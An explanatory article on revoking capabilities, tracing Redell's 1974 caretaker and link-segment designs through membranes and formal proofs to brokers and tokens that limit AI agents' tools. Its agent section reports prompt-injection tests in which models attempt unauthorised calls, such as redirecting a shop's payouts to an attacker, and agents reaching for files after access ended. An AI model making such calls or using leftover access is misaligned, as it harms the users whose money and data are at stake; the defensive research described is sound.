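# Redell's caretaker pattern and the revocation of AI agents' permissions

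## What is a capability, and how did Redell propose to take one back?

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its holder to use it. The resource might be a file, a stretch of memory or another program. A program can't address the resource without the reference, but once it holds the reference, it can use the resource without proving whom it is working for. According to Levy's *Early Capability Architectures* (1984), Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, in a design for an operating system that would run several programs at once and let them share resources safely.

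A capability is easy to give away but hard to take back. One well-known solution is the caretaker, a go-between that forwards requests to a resource until somebody switches it off. Programmers usually trace it to David Redell, who discussed it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Berkeley. Revocation has become a practical problem again with AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An agent that answers mail or pays invoices needs access to the mailbox or the account, and whoever granted the access may later want to end it. People cite Redell's thesis for the caretaker, but it is still worth reading on this problem because he found fault with caretakers and designed an alternative.

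### Access lists and capabilities

Most everyday systems instead use access control lists, in which each file has a list of users and what each may do with it. Capabilities and access control lists can look like two ways of storing the same information. Butler Lampson's 1971 access matrix has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource, so each column is an access control list and each row lists the capabilities of one user or program.

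Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, object that a table frozen at one moment hides the differences that matter. A capability combines a file's name with the right to use it, whereas under a list, a program supplies only the name and the operating system checks whether the program's user is on the file's list. Because keeping the lists current is tedious, in practice they name user accounts, and the system treats every program Alice starts as Alice. A capability system can give each running copy of a program its own small set of references. An object-capability system goes further by letting programs affect one another only through references they hold. A program can gain a new reference only by creating something or by receiving the reference from a program that already has it.

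Suppose Alice keeps a spreadsheet of household accounts. She can open it, so she has permission, the right to use something directly. Her accountant Bob cannot open it, but Alice reads him any figure he asks for over the phone. Bob has authority to read the spreadsheet without having permission, because authority covers every effect that a person or program can bring about, directly or through others. If Alice starts a game of solitaire on an ordinary computer, the game runs under her account and could open the spreadsheet too, although nobody chose to give it that right. This is ambient authority, which a program exercises because of whose account it runs under, without selecting it for the request. If Alice gives Bob a way to open the file himself, she is delegating, or passing some of her authority to another.

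Miller and Shapiro point out in *Paradigm Regained* that Unix has both styles. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, and the program must run with all of the user's rights over files so that it can open whatever files the user might name. The command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` produces the same result, but the shell, the program that reads the user's commands, opens both files first and passes the open connections to `cat`. `cat` could do its job with no other access.

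Ambient authority also lets one party trick another party's program. Miller and colleagues retell Norm Hardy's story of a compiler that had the right to write to a billing file named BILL. A user asked it to write debugging output to BILL, and it overwrote the bills. The trick would have failed if the user had needed to provide a capability for the output file instead of its name, because the user had no capability for BILL.

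### Why a copy cannot come back

On an access control list, withdrawing Bob's access means deleting a line. A capability system has no such line to delete.

In *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, Redell (1974) envisioned a future in which the public would share large central computers and do business on them, renting programs to strangers who might sublet them. Trust changes in such a market when, for example, an employee leaves the firm or a renter falls behind on the bill.

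In the typical system Redell describes, a capability contains an object's identity, its type, and a set of privileges, each of which allows one operation, such as reading or writing. Holders may copy it freely. Suppose program A gives program B a copy of its capability for an object X, and A's owner later comes to trust B less. Sending B a weaker capability would not reduce B's access, since B may have kept the old one and could then use the privileges of both. B may also have passed copies to programs that A has no record of. A therefore has no way to take back a privilege it has given. Banning copying would have been a poor remedy, because free copying was the main attraction of capabilities.

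### The remedies he weighed

Redell calls the caretaker a standard "escape hatch" in protection systems. A puts a program C between B and X, gives B a capability that allows only calls to C, and has C pass B's requests on to X. If trust in B falls, A gives C a weaker capability for X. Redell has three complaints. Every access requires a call to another program, which may take far more work than the access itself when B only needs to read or write memory. The interface also changes, because B holds a capability for a program where it expected one for a piece of memory, and must make a call where it would have stored a value. Finally, the caretaker is "merely a framework within which a solution can be implemented", because it does not specify which requests C should allow.

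That last complaint applies when several programs share a caretaker. If B and D are to have different rights, C must tell its callers apart and record what each may do, which means its author has to rebuild the underlying protection system. A separate caretaker for each program avoids this. But those caretakers only forward requests, and Redell remarks that one would hope to do that without the overhead of a full program call.

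Alternatively, A could keep control of B itself, with the right to search B's memory and weaken the capabilities there. B's owner must then trust A completely, so the method cannot be used between strangers. A also has to halt B during the search, or the capabilities become "moving targets". The search misses any copy that has already gone to a program outside A's control. A flag that forbids copying would prevent this, but it would also stop B from passing the capability along in an ordinary call.

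Ownership works better when the parties don't know each other. The owner of X could revoke access by changing X's internal identity number, but every outstanding capability for X would immediately point to nothing, no matter who held it. Redell describes a program D that has received capabilities for X from both B and C. If A withdraws B's access, D should lose the capability that came through B and keep the one that came through C. A list of programs cannot record that difference. B should also be able to take back what it gave D. Making B a co-owner would allow that, but it would also let B interfere with everyone else.

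### Link segments

The remaining option was indirection. A keeps the capability for X in a tiny new piece of memory, which Redell calls a link segment, and gives B a pointer to that segment.

To give B access to X, A creates a link segment and an "indirect" capability that points to it. A copies its own capability for X into the link, removes from that copy any privileges B shouldn't have, and gives B the indirect capability. When B uses it, the system follows it to the link and carries out the operation with the capability stored there, which B never obtains. B can give D access in the same way, through a link of its own. The system then follows the chain of links to its end, and D gets only the privileges that every capability along the chain allows. A can withdraw one privilege by removing it from the capability in its link, or withdraw all access by destroying the link. The link is in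 effect a caretaker in the form of data, so it needs no program call.

Redell was still not satisfied. A program could by mistake store an indirect capability in the very link it points to, and the system would follow the loop for ever. Large numbers of tiny segments would waste memory, and every access meant a walk along the chain. He concluded that revocation belonged in the lowest layer of the operating system, and set seven goals for it:

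1. Revocation takes effect immediately.
2. A granter can withdraw each privilege in a capability separately, for example writing but not reading.
3. A granter can withdraw privileges from some holders and leave others alone, without knowing where the copies have gone.
4. Anyone who passes a capability on can revoke it, whether or not they own the object.
5. Programs that use a capability need not know whether it is revocable.
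6. The cost is not excessive.
7. Revocation works correctly together with type extension, the facility by which programmers define new kinds of object on top of the built-in ones.

### The family tree

Redell saw two ways of building the link into the system. In one, A gets a separate capability whose only use is to cut or narrow the connection between B's capability and X. A project at Stanford Research Institute was exploring this approach, which has the advantage that A can lend the power to revoke to someone else, such as a bill collector, and later take it back. Redell preferred to make B's capability depend directly on A's because this was simpler, had less overhead, and let one mechanism serve both revocation and type extension. He admitted that the choice was not clear-cut.

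The dependencies form a family tree, with the object's first capability at the root. Redell provides two ways to copy a capability. Plain copying puts the new capability on the same node as the original, with the same privileges and powers, while an operation called "son" creates a new node underneath. Plain copying lets a program move a capability from one place in its memory to another. If every copy were a child, the moved capability would lose the original's power over its other children. Revoking a privilege at a node removes it from that node and every node below, without affecting its parents or siblings.

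This means A must decide, when it grants a capability, whether it might ever want to revoke that capability. Redell advises passing a revocable one whenever there is any doubt, because incomplete trust usually rests on incomplete knowledge and may well change.

### Revokers and lockers

He builds the tree by sealing capabilities in boxes, which can cover some parts of their contents and let others show through. A revoker box shows everything inside it except the identity number, which it covers with a new one. Sealing a capability in a revoker creates a new node in the tree, and the revoker's holder can black out privileges on it. (In the modern caretaker pattern, a "revoker" is instead a separate object that switches the caretaker off.) A locker box is transparent and only stops the holder from changing anything inside. A program that receives either box cannot remove it.

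In Redell's example, a professor wants to give a whole class access to a grading program. The professor seals the capability in a single revoker, keeps a copy, and then seals it again in a locker for each student. All the students have access, none of them can revoke it from the others, and the professor can revoke it for the whole class at once. To cut off a single student, the professor would need a separate revoker for each one, which adds overhead.

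The system can do all this without searching for copies, because every copy of a capability in a program's memory is only a short number that points to the same entry in a central table, where the system stores the box's privileges. One change to that entry therefore affects every copy, including those sealed inside the boxes that programmers use to define new kinds of object.

As an example of how the tree works, suppose A seals its capability for X in a revoker and gives B {read, write} access. B seals the capability it received in its own revoker, blocks writing, and gives D {read} access. Later, A withdraws B's read access.

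| | Privileges showing on A's revoker | Privileges showing on B's revoker | What B can do | What D can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | read, write | read | read, write | read |
| After | write | read | write | nothing |

D's rights are the intersection of the sets along the chain. At first this is {read, write} ∩ {read} = {read}, and afterwards it is {write} ∩ {read}, which is empty. A did not need to know that D existed. If D had also received a capability for X from another program, through a branch that bypasses A's revoker, that capability would still work. If B had given D a plain copy without a new box, D would have shared B's node and kept {write}.

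Redell noted that an "unrevoke" operation could restore blacked-out privileges just as easily, which would allow temporary suspension. He left it out of the basic design, partly because with it the system could no longer delete a table entry automatically when its last privilege was blacked out.

### Capabilities that expire on return

Programs commonly lend capabilities to another program for the length of a call, so it is clear in advance that access should end when the called program returns. Redell's design lets the caller mark which capabilities in the call should expire. The system seals each marked capability in a revoker, gives one copy to the called program, and keeps another on the stack, its record of calls in progress. When the called program returns, the system takes the copies off the stack and strips them of every privilege. Any copies the called program made or gave away stop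 working at the same moment, so the caller doesn't have to revoke them itself. Calls to trusted parts of the operating system can skip the revokers, and Redell expected the great majority of calls to be of this kind.

He also sketched a directory service that combines the two approaches. Each entry holds a capability and an access list. A program that presents a matching key receives a boxed copy of the capability, and a later change to the list reduces the privileges in copies already handed out.

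### What it would cost

Redell describes the design as unimplemented, and he bases his claims about its overhead on the behaviour of comparable machines. One problem he anticipated was that a malicious program sealing a capability once a millisecond could fill a table of a million words within minutes, so he proposed charging table space to each user's account.

Speed is the more obvious objection, since an access through a chain of boxes means several look-ups in the table. Redell's answer was to keep the results for recently used capabilities in fast hardware, one entry per capability however long its chain. After a revocation the system throws away the stored results for that object and works them out afresh when they are next needed. Paul Karger proposed a similar cache in 1988, and Miller and colleagues report that two later capability operating systems, KeyKOS and EROS, use the technique.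 I would not stretch

 that answer to a caretaker that runs code to judge each request, because a stored result cannot stand in for a decision that may come out differently next time. For links and boxes that only narrow privileges, it meets the objection.

The family tree resembles the Capability Derivation Tree in seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose manual still has a section on it in version 15.0.0. The resemblance has limits. A mailing-list post, *Support for multiple levels of derived capabilities?*, quotes an older manual as allowing ordinary capabilities only one level of derived capabilities, which would rule out a chain in which A can revoke from B and B from C.

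People today credit Redell with something slightly different from what he proposed. Miller and colleagues describe a pair of forwarding objects, one for the user and one for the person who may want to revoke, and write that Redell described "exactly this method". Miller and Shapiro, more carefully, call their caretaker a slight simplification of his. Miller and colleagues' description fits Redell's link segments fairly well, since A keeps control of the link and B can only use it. The separate revoking object is also close to the alternative he set aside, in which the power to revoke is a separate capability. The design he recommended has no such object, and A revokes with its own copy of the boxed capability that B holds.

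## How does a caretaker work, and when does it leak?

The caretaker that programmers learn today comes from Miller and Shapiro, who wrote it in E, an object-capability language. Their function takes a resource and returns two objects that share one variable. The caretaker forwards every message to whatever the variable holds, and the revoker empties the variable. Alice gives Bob the caretaker and keeps the revoker. In JavaScript, the same idea takes about ten lines:

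```javascript
function makeCaretaker(target) {
  const caretaker = new Proxy({}, {
    get: (_, verb) => (...args) => {
      if (target === null) throw new Error("revoked");
      return target[verb](...args);
    }
  });
  const revoker = { revoke() { target = null; } };
  return [caretaker, revoker];
}
```

`Proxy` is a JavaScript feature that intercepts operations on an object. Here it intercepts whatever method name the caller uses and returns a function that looks up `target` when called. The caretaker needs no list of the resource's methods, so one function works for every kind of resource. Bob also calls the same methods he would call on the original, so Redell's complaint that a caretaker changes the interface doesn't apply, at least in a language where programs do everything through method calls.

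Suppose Alice's household spreadsheet is a small object, and Bob, her accountant, passes his reference to an assistant called Ted.

```javascript
const sheet = {
  total: 0,
  add(n) { this.total += n; },
  read() { return this.total; }
};
const [bobSheet, revoker] = makeCaretaker(sheet);
const tedSheet = bobSheet;   // Bob passes his reference to Ted

bobSheet.add(40);
bobSheet.read();             // 40
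revoker.revoke();
bobSheet.read();             // Error: revoked
tedSheet.read();             // Error: revoked
sheet.read();                // 40
```

When Bob first calls `read`, the forwarding function finds the spreadsheet in `target`, calls the spreadsheet's own `read` and returns the answer. Alice then sets `target` to null. Bob's next call fails at the check. Ted's call fails there too, because his reference leads to the same caretaker. Alice's own reference bypasses the caretaker and still works.

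Caretakers can form chains, as Redell's links do. If Bob had called `makeCaretaker(bobSheet)` and given Ted the result, he could have revoked only Ted's access.

### The dispute over revocation

In 2001 Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote that when capabilities are unforgeable references, "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". Miller and colleagues call this the Irrevocability Myth, but grant that it is partly true, because nobody except the holder can remove a capability, not even the creator of the resource. After Alice calls `revoke`, Bob still has `bobSheet`, but he can no longer use it to reach the resource.

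Chander, Dean and Mitchell analyse only permission, while Miller and Shapiro also consider authority. Bob had permission to use the caretaker but never the spreadsheet itself, and he still has that permission. Miller and Shapiro therefore agree that Alice has revoked no permission. But Bob has lost authority, because he can no longer affect the spreadsheet or learn anything from it.

Alice cares about what happens to her spreadsheet, so authority seems the right thing for her to track, but it is harder to establish than permission. A map of who holds references to what shows who has permission, but it can't rule out that the caretaker might one day give Bob a direct reference to the spreadsheet. To rule that out, Alice has to know how the caretaker's code behaves.

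The reply also depends on what a capability is. Teachers often compare capabilities to keys that people can copy but not forge. In that model only people hold keys, so Alice cannot build a go-between that Bob can open and that itself holds a key to the spreadsheet. Miller and colleagues accept that revocation is impossible in such a model. They argue that Chander, Dean and Mitchell, whose rules let any program pass a capability to any other, had in effect modelled keys. In an object-capability system, Bob can pass something to Ted only if Bob already has a reference to Ted.

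Some real systems do resemble keys. Tahoe-LAFS, a distributed file store, uses strings of random characters as capabilities. *capability revocation etc* (Card, 2016), a mailing-list post, quotes the project's newsletter as warning that there is no reliable way to revoke access to the data once somebody has shared such a string. A programmer could still build a caretaker by writing a server that holds the string and answers Bob's requests, as long as Bob never sees the string.

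### The leak in the footnote

Miller and Shapiro concede in a footnote that their simple caretaker assumes the resource will not give its clients direct access to itself. Well-meaning code can easily break this assumption, because many programmers write methods that return the object they belong to so that callers can chain calls in one line.

```javascript
const ledger = {
  total: 0,
  add(n) { this.total += n; return this; },  // allows ledger.add(40).add(15)
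  read() { return this.total; }
};
const [bobLedger, ledgerRevoker] = makeCaretaker(ledger);
const direct = bobLedger.add(40);   // the ledger itself
ledgerRevoker.revoke();
bobLedger.read();                   // Error: revoked
direct.read();                      // 40
```

The caretaker forwarded `add` correctly and returned the result without checking it. The result was the ledger, so Bob now has a reference to it that bypasses the caretaker, and Alice's revoker has no effect on that reference.

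The first spreadsheet was not safe either. Every ordinary JavaScript object inherits a method called `valueOf`, which returns the object itself, so Bob could have called `bobSheet.valueOf()` at any time before revocation to get the raw spreadsheet. A resource can also leak through arguments. If it lets clients register for updates, Bob can pass in an object of his own, and the resource may pass itself as an argument when it calls a method on that object.

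### Membranes

A membrane closes these routes by wrapping every reference that crosses it, in either direction, and tying all the wrappers to one switch.

```javascript
function makeMembrane(root) {
  let live = true;
  const wrap = (x) => {
    if (Object(x) !== x) return x;   // numbers, text and so on
    return new Proxy({}, {
      get: (_, verb) => (...args) => {
        if (!live) throw new Error("revoked");
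        return wrap(x[verb](...args.map(wrap)));
      }
    });
  };
  return [wrap(root), { revoke() { live = false; } }];
}
```

If Alice gives Bob the ledger through this function, `add(40)` still returns the ledger, but `wrap` puts a new proxy around it before Bob receives it. When Alice turns off the switch, both proxies stop working. The call to `args.map(wrap)` prevents the update trick by giving the ledger a wrapped version of Bob's object. When the ledger calls that object with itself as the argument, the wrapper wraps the ledger before passing it to Bob's object.

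This sketch handles method calls but not plain properties or bare functions. If the ledger threw an error containing a reference to itself, that reference would get through. The sketch also wraps an object again when Bob hands it back, so the ledger could not match it to the object it gave out earlier. More complete membranes remove the wrapper when an object returns to its own side. Yang (2013) points out that unwrapping skips the security check, which is acceptable only because nothing outside the object's own side can reach the unwrapped object.

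Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), illustrates membranes as the boundaries of compartments and credits Marc Stiegler with the example. Membranes were already in use by then. Murray's *Analysing Object-Capability Security* lists them in several capability systems, including KeyKOS. Google's Caja, a system for running untrusted JavaScript inside web pages, also relied on them.

JavaScript now has a built-in revocable proxy. `Proxy.revocable(target, {})` returns a proxy and a `revoke` function, and once someone calls `revoke`, every operation on the proxy throws an error. With an empty set of rules (the `{}`), the proxy covers only `target` itself. If the spreadsheet had a property `history` that held another object, Bob could read `proxy.history`, keep that object, and go on using it after the revocation. Programmers can build a membrane out of revocable proxies, but they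 have to write the wrapping themselves.

A membrane also has to recognise the references that pass through it. The code above lets text through unchanged, which is safe only if text gives no access to anything. In Tahoe-LAFS, a string of text can give access to a directory. The system's designers wanted anyone with read-only access to a directory to get only read-only access to its contents. Stefan and Mitchell, in *Analysing Object-Capability Patterns With Murϕ*, got around this restriction on the project's public test grid. One user saved the directory's read-write string in a file inside the directory. A second user, who had only read access, opened the file and could then write to the directory.

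### Checking the pattern by machine

*Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) repeats Drossopoulou and Noble's earlier caution that object capabilities make secure programs possible but do not guarantee that any particular program is secure. Several researchers have therefore checked caretakers and membranes formally.

Murray begins with an architect who shares blueprints with a builder through a file. The architect puts a read-only forwarder in front of the file and a revocable forwarder in front of that, so the builder can read the file until the architect revokes access, but can never write to it. To test such patterns, Murray described them in CSP, a notation for programs that exchange messages, and used the FDR tool to search for any sequence of messages that broke the intended rule. He let the surrounding objects do anything the system allowed, including using any reference they held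 and passing it to any object they could reach.

He ran each test for two settings. In the first, a single-threaded language, only one object is active at a time. In the second, an operating system, many programs run at once. The plain membrane kept its promise in both. The revocable membrane kept it in the language but failed in the operating system, where FDR found this sequence:

1. The membrane receives a call and asks the switch whether access is still on. The switch answers yes.
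2. Alice calls the revoker, which turns the switch off and reports that it has finished.
3. The membrane, acting on the earlier answer, forwards the call.

A request gets through after Alice has been told that access is over. The gap is narrow, since any call that reaches the check after step 2 will fail. The JavaScript versions above do not have this gap, because no other code can run between their check and the call that follows.

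Mitchell, one of the three researchers who had called revocation infeasible, returned to the subject with Stefan ten years later. They rebuilt the patterns for a different checker, Murϕ, which checks every state a small system can reach. They found the same race and reproduced it in running code, using the part of E that sends messages between machines, with the resource, forwarder and switch in separate processes. They also found a weakness Murray had not reported. The message that turns the switch off takes time to arrive, so Bob can postpone his own revocation if he can flood the network.

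Their repair puts the switch and the reference to the resource into one object, which checks the switch and forwards the request in a single step. Bob's forwarder only passes requests to that object. Murϕ explored 13,720,000 states of the repaired version without finding a violation. The repair doesn't address delayed messages, so they suggest merging the object with Alice herself, which means her decision doesn't have to be sent anywhere. The original caretaker was already close to this design, since its two halves share one variable in one program. The race appears when somebody puts the switch and the forwarder on different machines.

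Both studies examined small, fixed sets of objects, and neither modelled the creation of new ones. Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017), in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*, removed that restriction by writing general proofs, which they checked with the proof assistant Coq. They call a value "low" if it is safe to share with untrusted code because no code can extract a direct reference to private data from it. Their caretaker wraps functions, and they prove that the wrapped function is low if the original function, given any low value, returns a low value and preserves whatever rule the owner wants to maintain. The first half of that condition restates Miller and Shapiro's footnote as something a programmer has to prove before using the caretaker, and the ledger's `add` would fail it.

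For membranes, the proof follows the two directions of travel. If *f* is a function on the trusted side, the outside world receives

wrap ∘ *f* ∘ unwrap

so an argument from outside goes through the inward conversion, *f* runs, and the result goes through the outward one. A function inside the result gets the same treatment in the same directions, while for a function inside the argument the directions are reversed.

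Swasey and colleagues allow many threads to run at once and use a lock to avoid Murray's race. Each wrapped call holds the lock from the check until the function returns, and the owner needs the same lock to switch the caretaker off. Once the caretaker is off, no wrapped call can still be running. However, only one call can run at a time, and the owner has to wait for it to finish. If a wrapped function never returns, the owner can never revoke it. Stefan and Mitchell's repair has a similar drawback whenever the forwarding object has to wait for an answer before it can handle the next message.

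### Who has access?

Karger and Herbert raised a different objection in 1984. After a break-in, a security officer needs to know who has access to the compromised resource, so Karger and Herbert proposed a system that would list every program with permission to use it. Miller and Shapiro point out that this list would omit Bob, because he holds only a caretaker. Alice followed good practice by giving Bob less than full access, but this also hid him from the investigation.

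A resource's owner can give each recipient a separate caretaker that keeps a record. Spritely Institute's *The Heart of Spritely* gives an example in which Lauren, who runs a community blog, wants Robert to help edit it. She makes a caretaker labelled "Robert" that logs his name and the details of each request before forwarding it. When she finds that somebody has retitled her article, she sees from the log that the request came through Robert's caretaker. She switches it off, talks to him, and switches it on again. Redell left this last step, "unrevoke", out of his basic design. The code checks for revocation before it writes to the log, so it doesn't record requests that Robert makes while he is cut off, though an investigator would probably want to see those too.

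The label shows who received the caretaker, which may not be who used it. Later in the example, Robert arranges for a schoolteacher to approve a pupil's article while Robert is on holiday. When the article appears, Lauren reads the log and asks why Robert is working. Spritely Institute regards this as a feature, since Lauren holds Robert responsible for whatever happens through his caretaker, whoever he shares it with.

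*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) presents Horton, a protocol that keeps a more detailed record. When Robert passes his access to the teacher, Horton creates a new go-between in the teacher's name instead of just copying Robert's reference, and records that Robert made the introduction. Lauren can then tell the teacher's requests from Robert's and cut off either person's access.

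This works only if Robert uses the protocol. He could keep his own caretaker and relay the teacher's requests himself, just as Alice read figures to Bob over the phone. The log would then show only Robert. Karger and Herbert's officer can find out who is answerable for each request that reached the resource, but not everyone on whose behalf it was made. Access control lists have the same limitation, since Alice's phone calls would not appear on one either.

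## How can an AI agent's tools and credentials be made revocable?

An AI agent usually starts work with all the access it might need. Its developers give it a fixed list of tools, which are functions the language model can call, and a set of credentials, which are keys or tokens that a service accepts as proof of permission. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically choose the credentials when they configure the agent and cover every task its role might involve. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao note in *AGENTCAP* (2026) that the credentials often stay valid for a whole session. Agents are useful because they can work out for themselves how to reach a goal, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says this flexibility tempts developers to grant broad access at the start.

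Consumer products work in much the same way. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reported that people who connected Gmail or Slack to ChatGPT or Claude approved a preset list of permissions once, and later calls went ahead without further approval. Such connections generally use OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you allow an app to see your calendar. The app receives a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who has a copy. A leaked token is therefore a breach in itself, and *Beyond OAuth* (2026) adds that the service cannot distinguish one permitted use of the token from another.

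Suppose Alice has an agent that reads her mail, updates the household spreadsheet and pays bills. If she wants to stop only the payments, she needs a switch between the agent and the payment service.

### What the common frameworks check

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits specific versions of the public source code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. The audit checked whether, after the model proposes a call, any code compares the actual values in the call with a policy and refuses the call unless the policy allows it.

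None of the three does this by default. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. LlamaIndex looks up the name and passes on whatever arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit restricts the agent to a list of actions and to the rights of its key, but within those limits it forwards the amount and the customer that the model chose. Developers can add checks or human approval themselves. (The "capability gate" of the title is the list of available tools, which has little to do with unforgeable references.)

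To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a mock shop and supplied a model output containing a call to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the call. Models can produce such calls after a prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent reads. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account was not on the shop's approved list. In a companion test of 27 models, twelve cheaper models attempted unauthorised calls in 60.3% of attacks on average, and fifteen flagship models did so in 18.9%.

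ScopeGate refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to bypass it. It also refused all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that had 40 tries and saw the reasons for earlier refusals. These results are weaker evidence than the audit because ScopeGate's author also designed the tests, whereas anyone can confirm the audit by reading the code.

The audit is about authorisation, but revocation needs the same check on each call. Without one, Alice can revoke access only by cancelling the key at the payment service. Even with a check, she could not use ScopeGate to withdraw permission to make payments halfway through a conversation, because its policy must stay fixed until the conversation ends so that an attacker cannot alter it.

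### Where the switch can go

| Design | What the agent holds | Who can revoke | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object reference | A reference to a caretaker | Whoever holds the revoker | When the revoker's message reaches the caretaker |
| Broker | A request channel or a handle that only the broker accepts | Whoever controls the broker's records | At the next call |
| Signed token, checked offline | The token | Nobody, until it expires | At expiry |
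| Signed token, checked against a live list | The token | Whoever controls the list | At the next call after the list changes |

### Object references

Endo, an open-source object-capability framework for JavaScript, comes closest to the original caretaker. Its documentation links to talks by Mark Miller and describes the project as building on Caja. Two blockchain companies, Agoric and MetaMask, already use one part of Endo, a hardened form of JavaScript, in production to contain third-party plug-ins.

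The Familiar, a newer program from the same project, is meant to let people manage what their bots and apps can reach. People choose their own name for each capability, so revocation has to work through those names. In a mailing-list thread that Karp (2026) began under the title *Delegation technologies*, Kris Kowal, the Familiar's technical lead, explained that deleting one name may not be enough because another may still hold the same reference. Kowal described a screen that would list every local name leading to the reference and let the user delete all of them with one button or only some. These controls were still planned in February 2026, when Miller expected the delete-all button soon and selective deletion much later, while Kowal expected both soon.

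Kowal also gave a reason for building in caretakers early. In an April 2026 Hacker News discussion that zmanian started, Kowal advised designers to assume that all the bots in a network share every capability they receive. A caretaker works well with shared access, but only if the user granted that access through one in the first place. Redell similarly advised granting revocable capabilities whenever in doubt.

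### Brokers

Gmail and Stripe accept tokens, not JavaScript references, so a broker keeps the credential and makes approved calls for the agent. Because the agent never sees the credential, the owner can revoke the agent's access without replacing the credential.

In MiniScope, the broker starts with no permissions. The agent submits a plan, the broker works out the smallest set of permissions that covers it, and the user approves or refuses any that are new. The broker then checks each call and uses the real credential only if the call falls within what the user granted. Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and found that it added 1–6% to the time a task took. When language models chose the permissions instead, commercial models reached only 70–83% of the optimum and open models 20–34%. In a simulation of three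 months of Gmail use, the broker asked for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the kind of user. The tests did not measure revocation, although the record of grants is an obvious place for the user to revoke permissions. MiniScope also cannot stop a misled agent from making a harmful call that its current permissions allow.

AgentCap authorises an agent's tool calls one at a time. It connects to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for giving agents access to tools and data. A policy engine examines each proposed call and, if it approves, issues a signed token for that action. In a sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source such as the user's own instructions. Before forwarding a call,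 a separate gateway checks the token's signature and expiry, whether anyone has revoked it, and how many calls remain.

AgentCap can also revoke permissions automatically. Each agent has a trust score *t*, which starts at 0.8. After a normal outcome the score becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), and after an anomaly it becomes 0.7*t*. Three anomalies in a row lower the initial score to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. The agent loses the right to change anything after the second anomaly and loses all its permissions after the third. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so even one anomaly blocks new payments. From 0.56, the agent would need 79 normal outcomes to qualify again. Refusals by the policy engine count as anomalies, so an honest mistake lowers the score as much as an attack does.

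Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of tasks with planted instructions. On AgentDojo's 949 attacks, the success rate fell from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent's 1,054 attacks, it fell from 23.24% to 8.63% with GPT-4o and from 11.95% to zero with GPT-5.4. The agents' completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points. These figures come from single runs and measure how well AgentCap blocks hijacked calls. In the test relevant to revocation, which tried 23 settings for the trust score, an agent lost all access after one to ten anomalies.

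*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tests revocation most directly, using a system called PORTICO that supervises coding agents. In one example, an agent that has to add a timeout setting to a program starts with access to one source file and its tests, then requests permission to edit a second file. PORTICO checks the request against a contract that the developers wrote beforehand and issues a handle, a reference that works only through PORTICO and only for this grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the tools it shows the model. The model may still refer to the file by name, but it cannot open the file without a new grant.

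Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same moments but never revoked them. In ten runs, the agent tried to reread a file after its reason for access had ended. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed them all. In six prepared cases that used an old handle to write to a file, PORTICO allowed none of the writes and the other version allowed all six. Six further cases with a live model had the same result. These results follow almost directly from how the two systems are defined, so they confirm that PORTICO works as designed but don't show how often agents misuse leftover access.

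Revoking permissions can keep agents from finishing their tasks. In one set of 42 combinations of task and model, agents finished 31 under PORTICO and all 42 when nothing expired. Some contracts closed access too early or gave no way to reopen it, and some models failed to request access again. In another run, agents under PORTICO finished all 14 tasks, which came from real software projects. Task completion seems to depend heavily on how well the contract is written.

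PORTICO processes requests one at a time. Santos-Grueiro warns that a version processing several at once would have to check the handle again immediately before each effect, because the handle could be revoked after the first check. Murray found the same race in the revocable membrane.

These brokers resemble caretakers more than they descend from them. AgentCap cites Hardy's story of the compiler and the bills, and PORTICO cites the later capability systems Capsicum and CHERI, but neither cites Redell or Mark Miller. *DelegateGuard* (2026) has perhaps the most familiar structure. Its table records each capability's parent, and revoking a capability also revokes all its descendants, much as in Redell's family tree. All of these are research systems. PORTICO includes a tool developers can try in their own projects, but the published results come from controlled tests.

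### Signed tokens and delay

A signed token lists what its holder may do and carries the issuer's signature. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, which is useful when an agent works with many companies. In 2025, South and colleagues proposed using such tokens for "authenticated delegation". *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) describes their proposal as extending OAuth and a related login standard, OpenID Connect, with credentials specific to each agent. Alice could then cancel one agent's credential without affecting her own login or her other agents.

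Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let a holder narrow a token before passing it on. The service starts with a secret key *k* and computes a signature from the token's identifier. Each added restriction, or caveat, produces a new signature from the previous one:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, caveat *i*)

HMAC is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. An agent can add the caveat "read only" to a macaroon and give the result to a helper, but the helper cannot remove the caveat, because that would require the earlier signature. The service has the secret key *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain of signatures. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) lists a system called CAPMAS that uses macaroons for agents.

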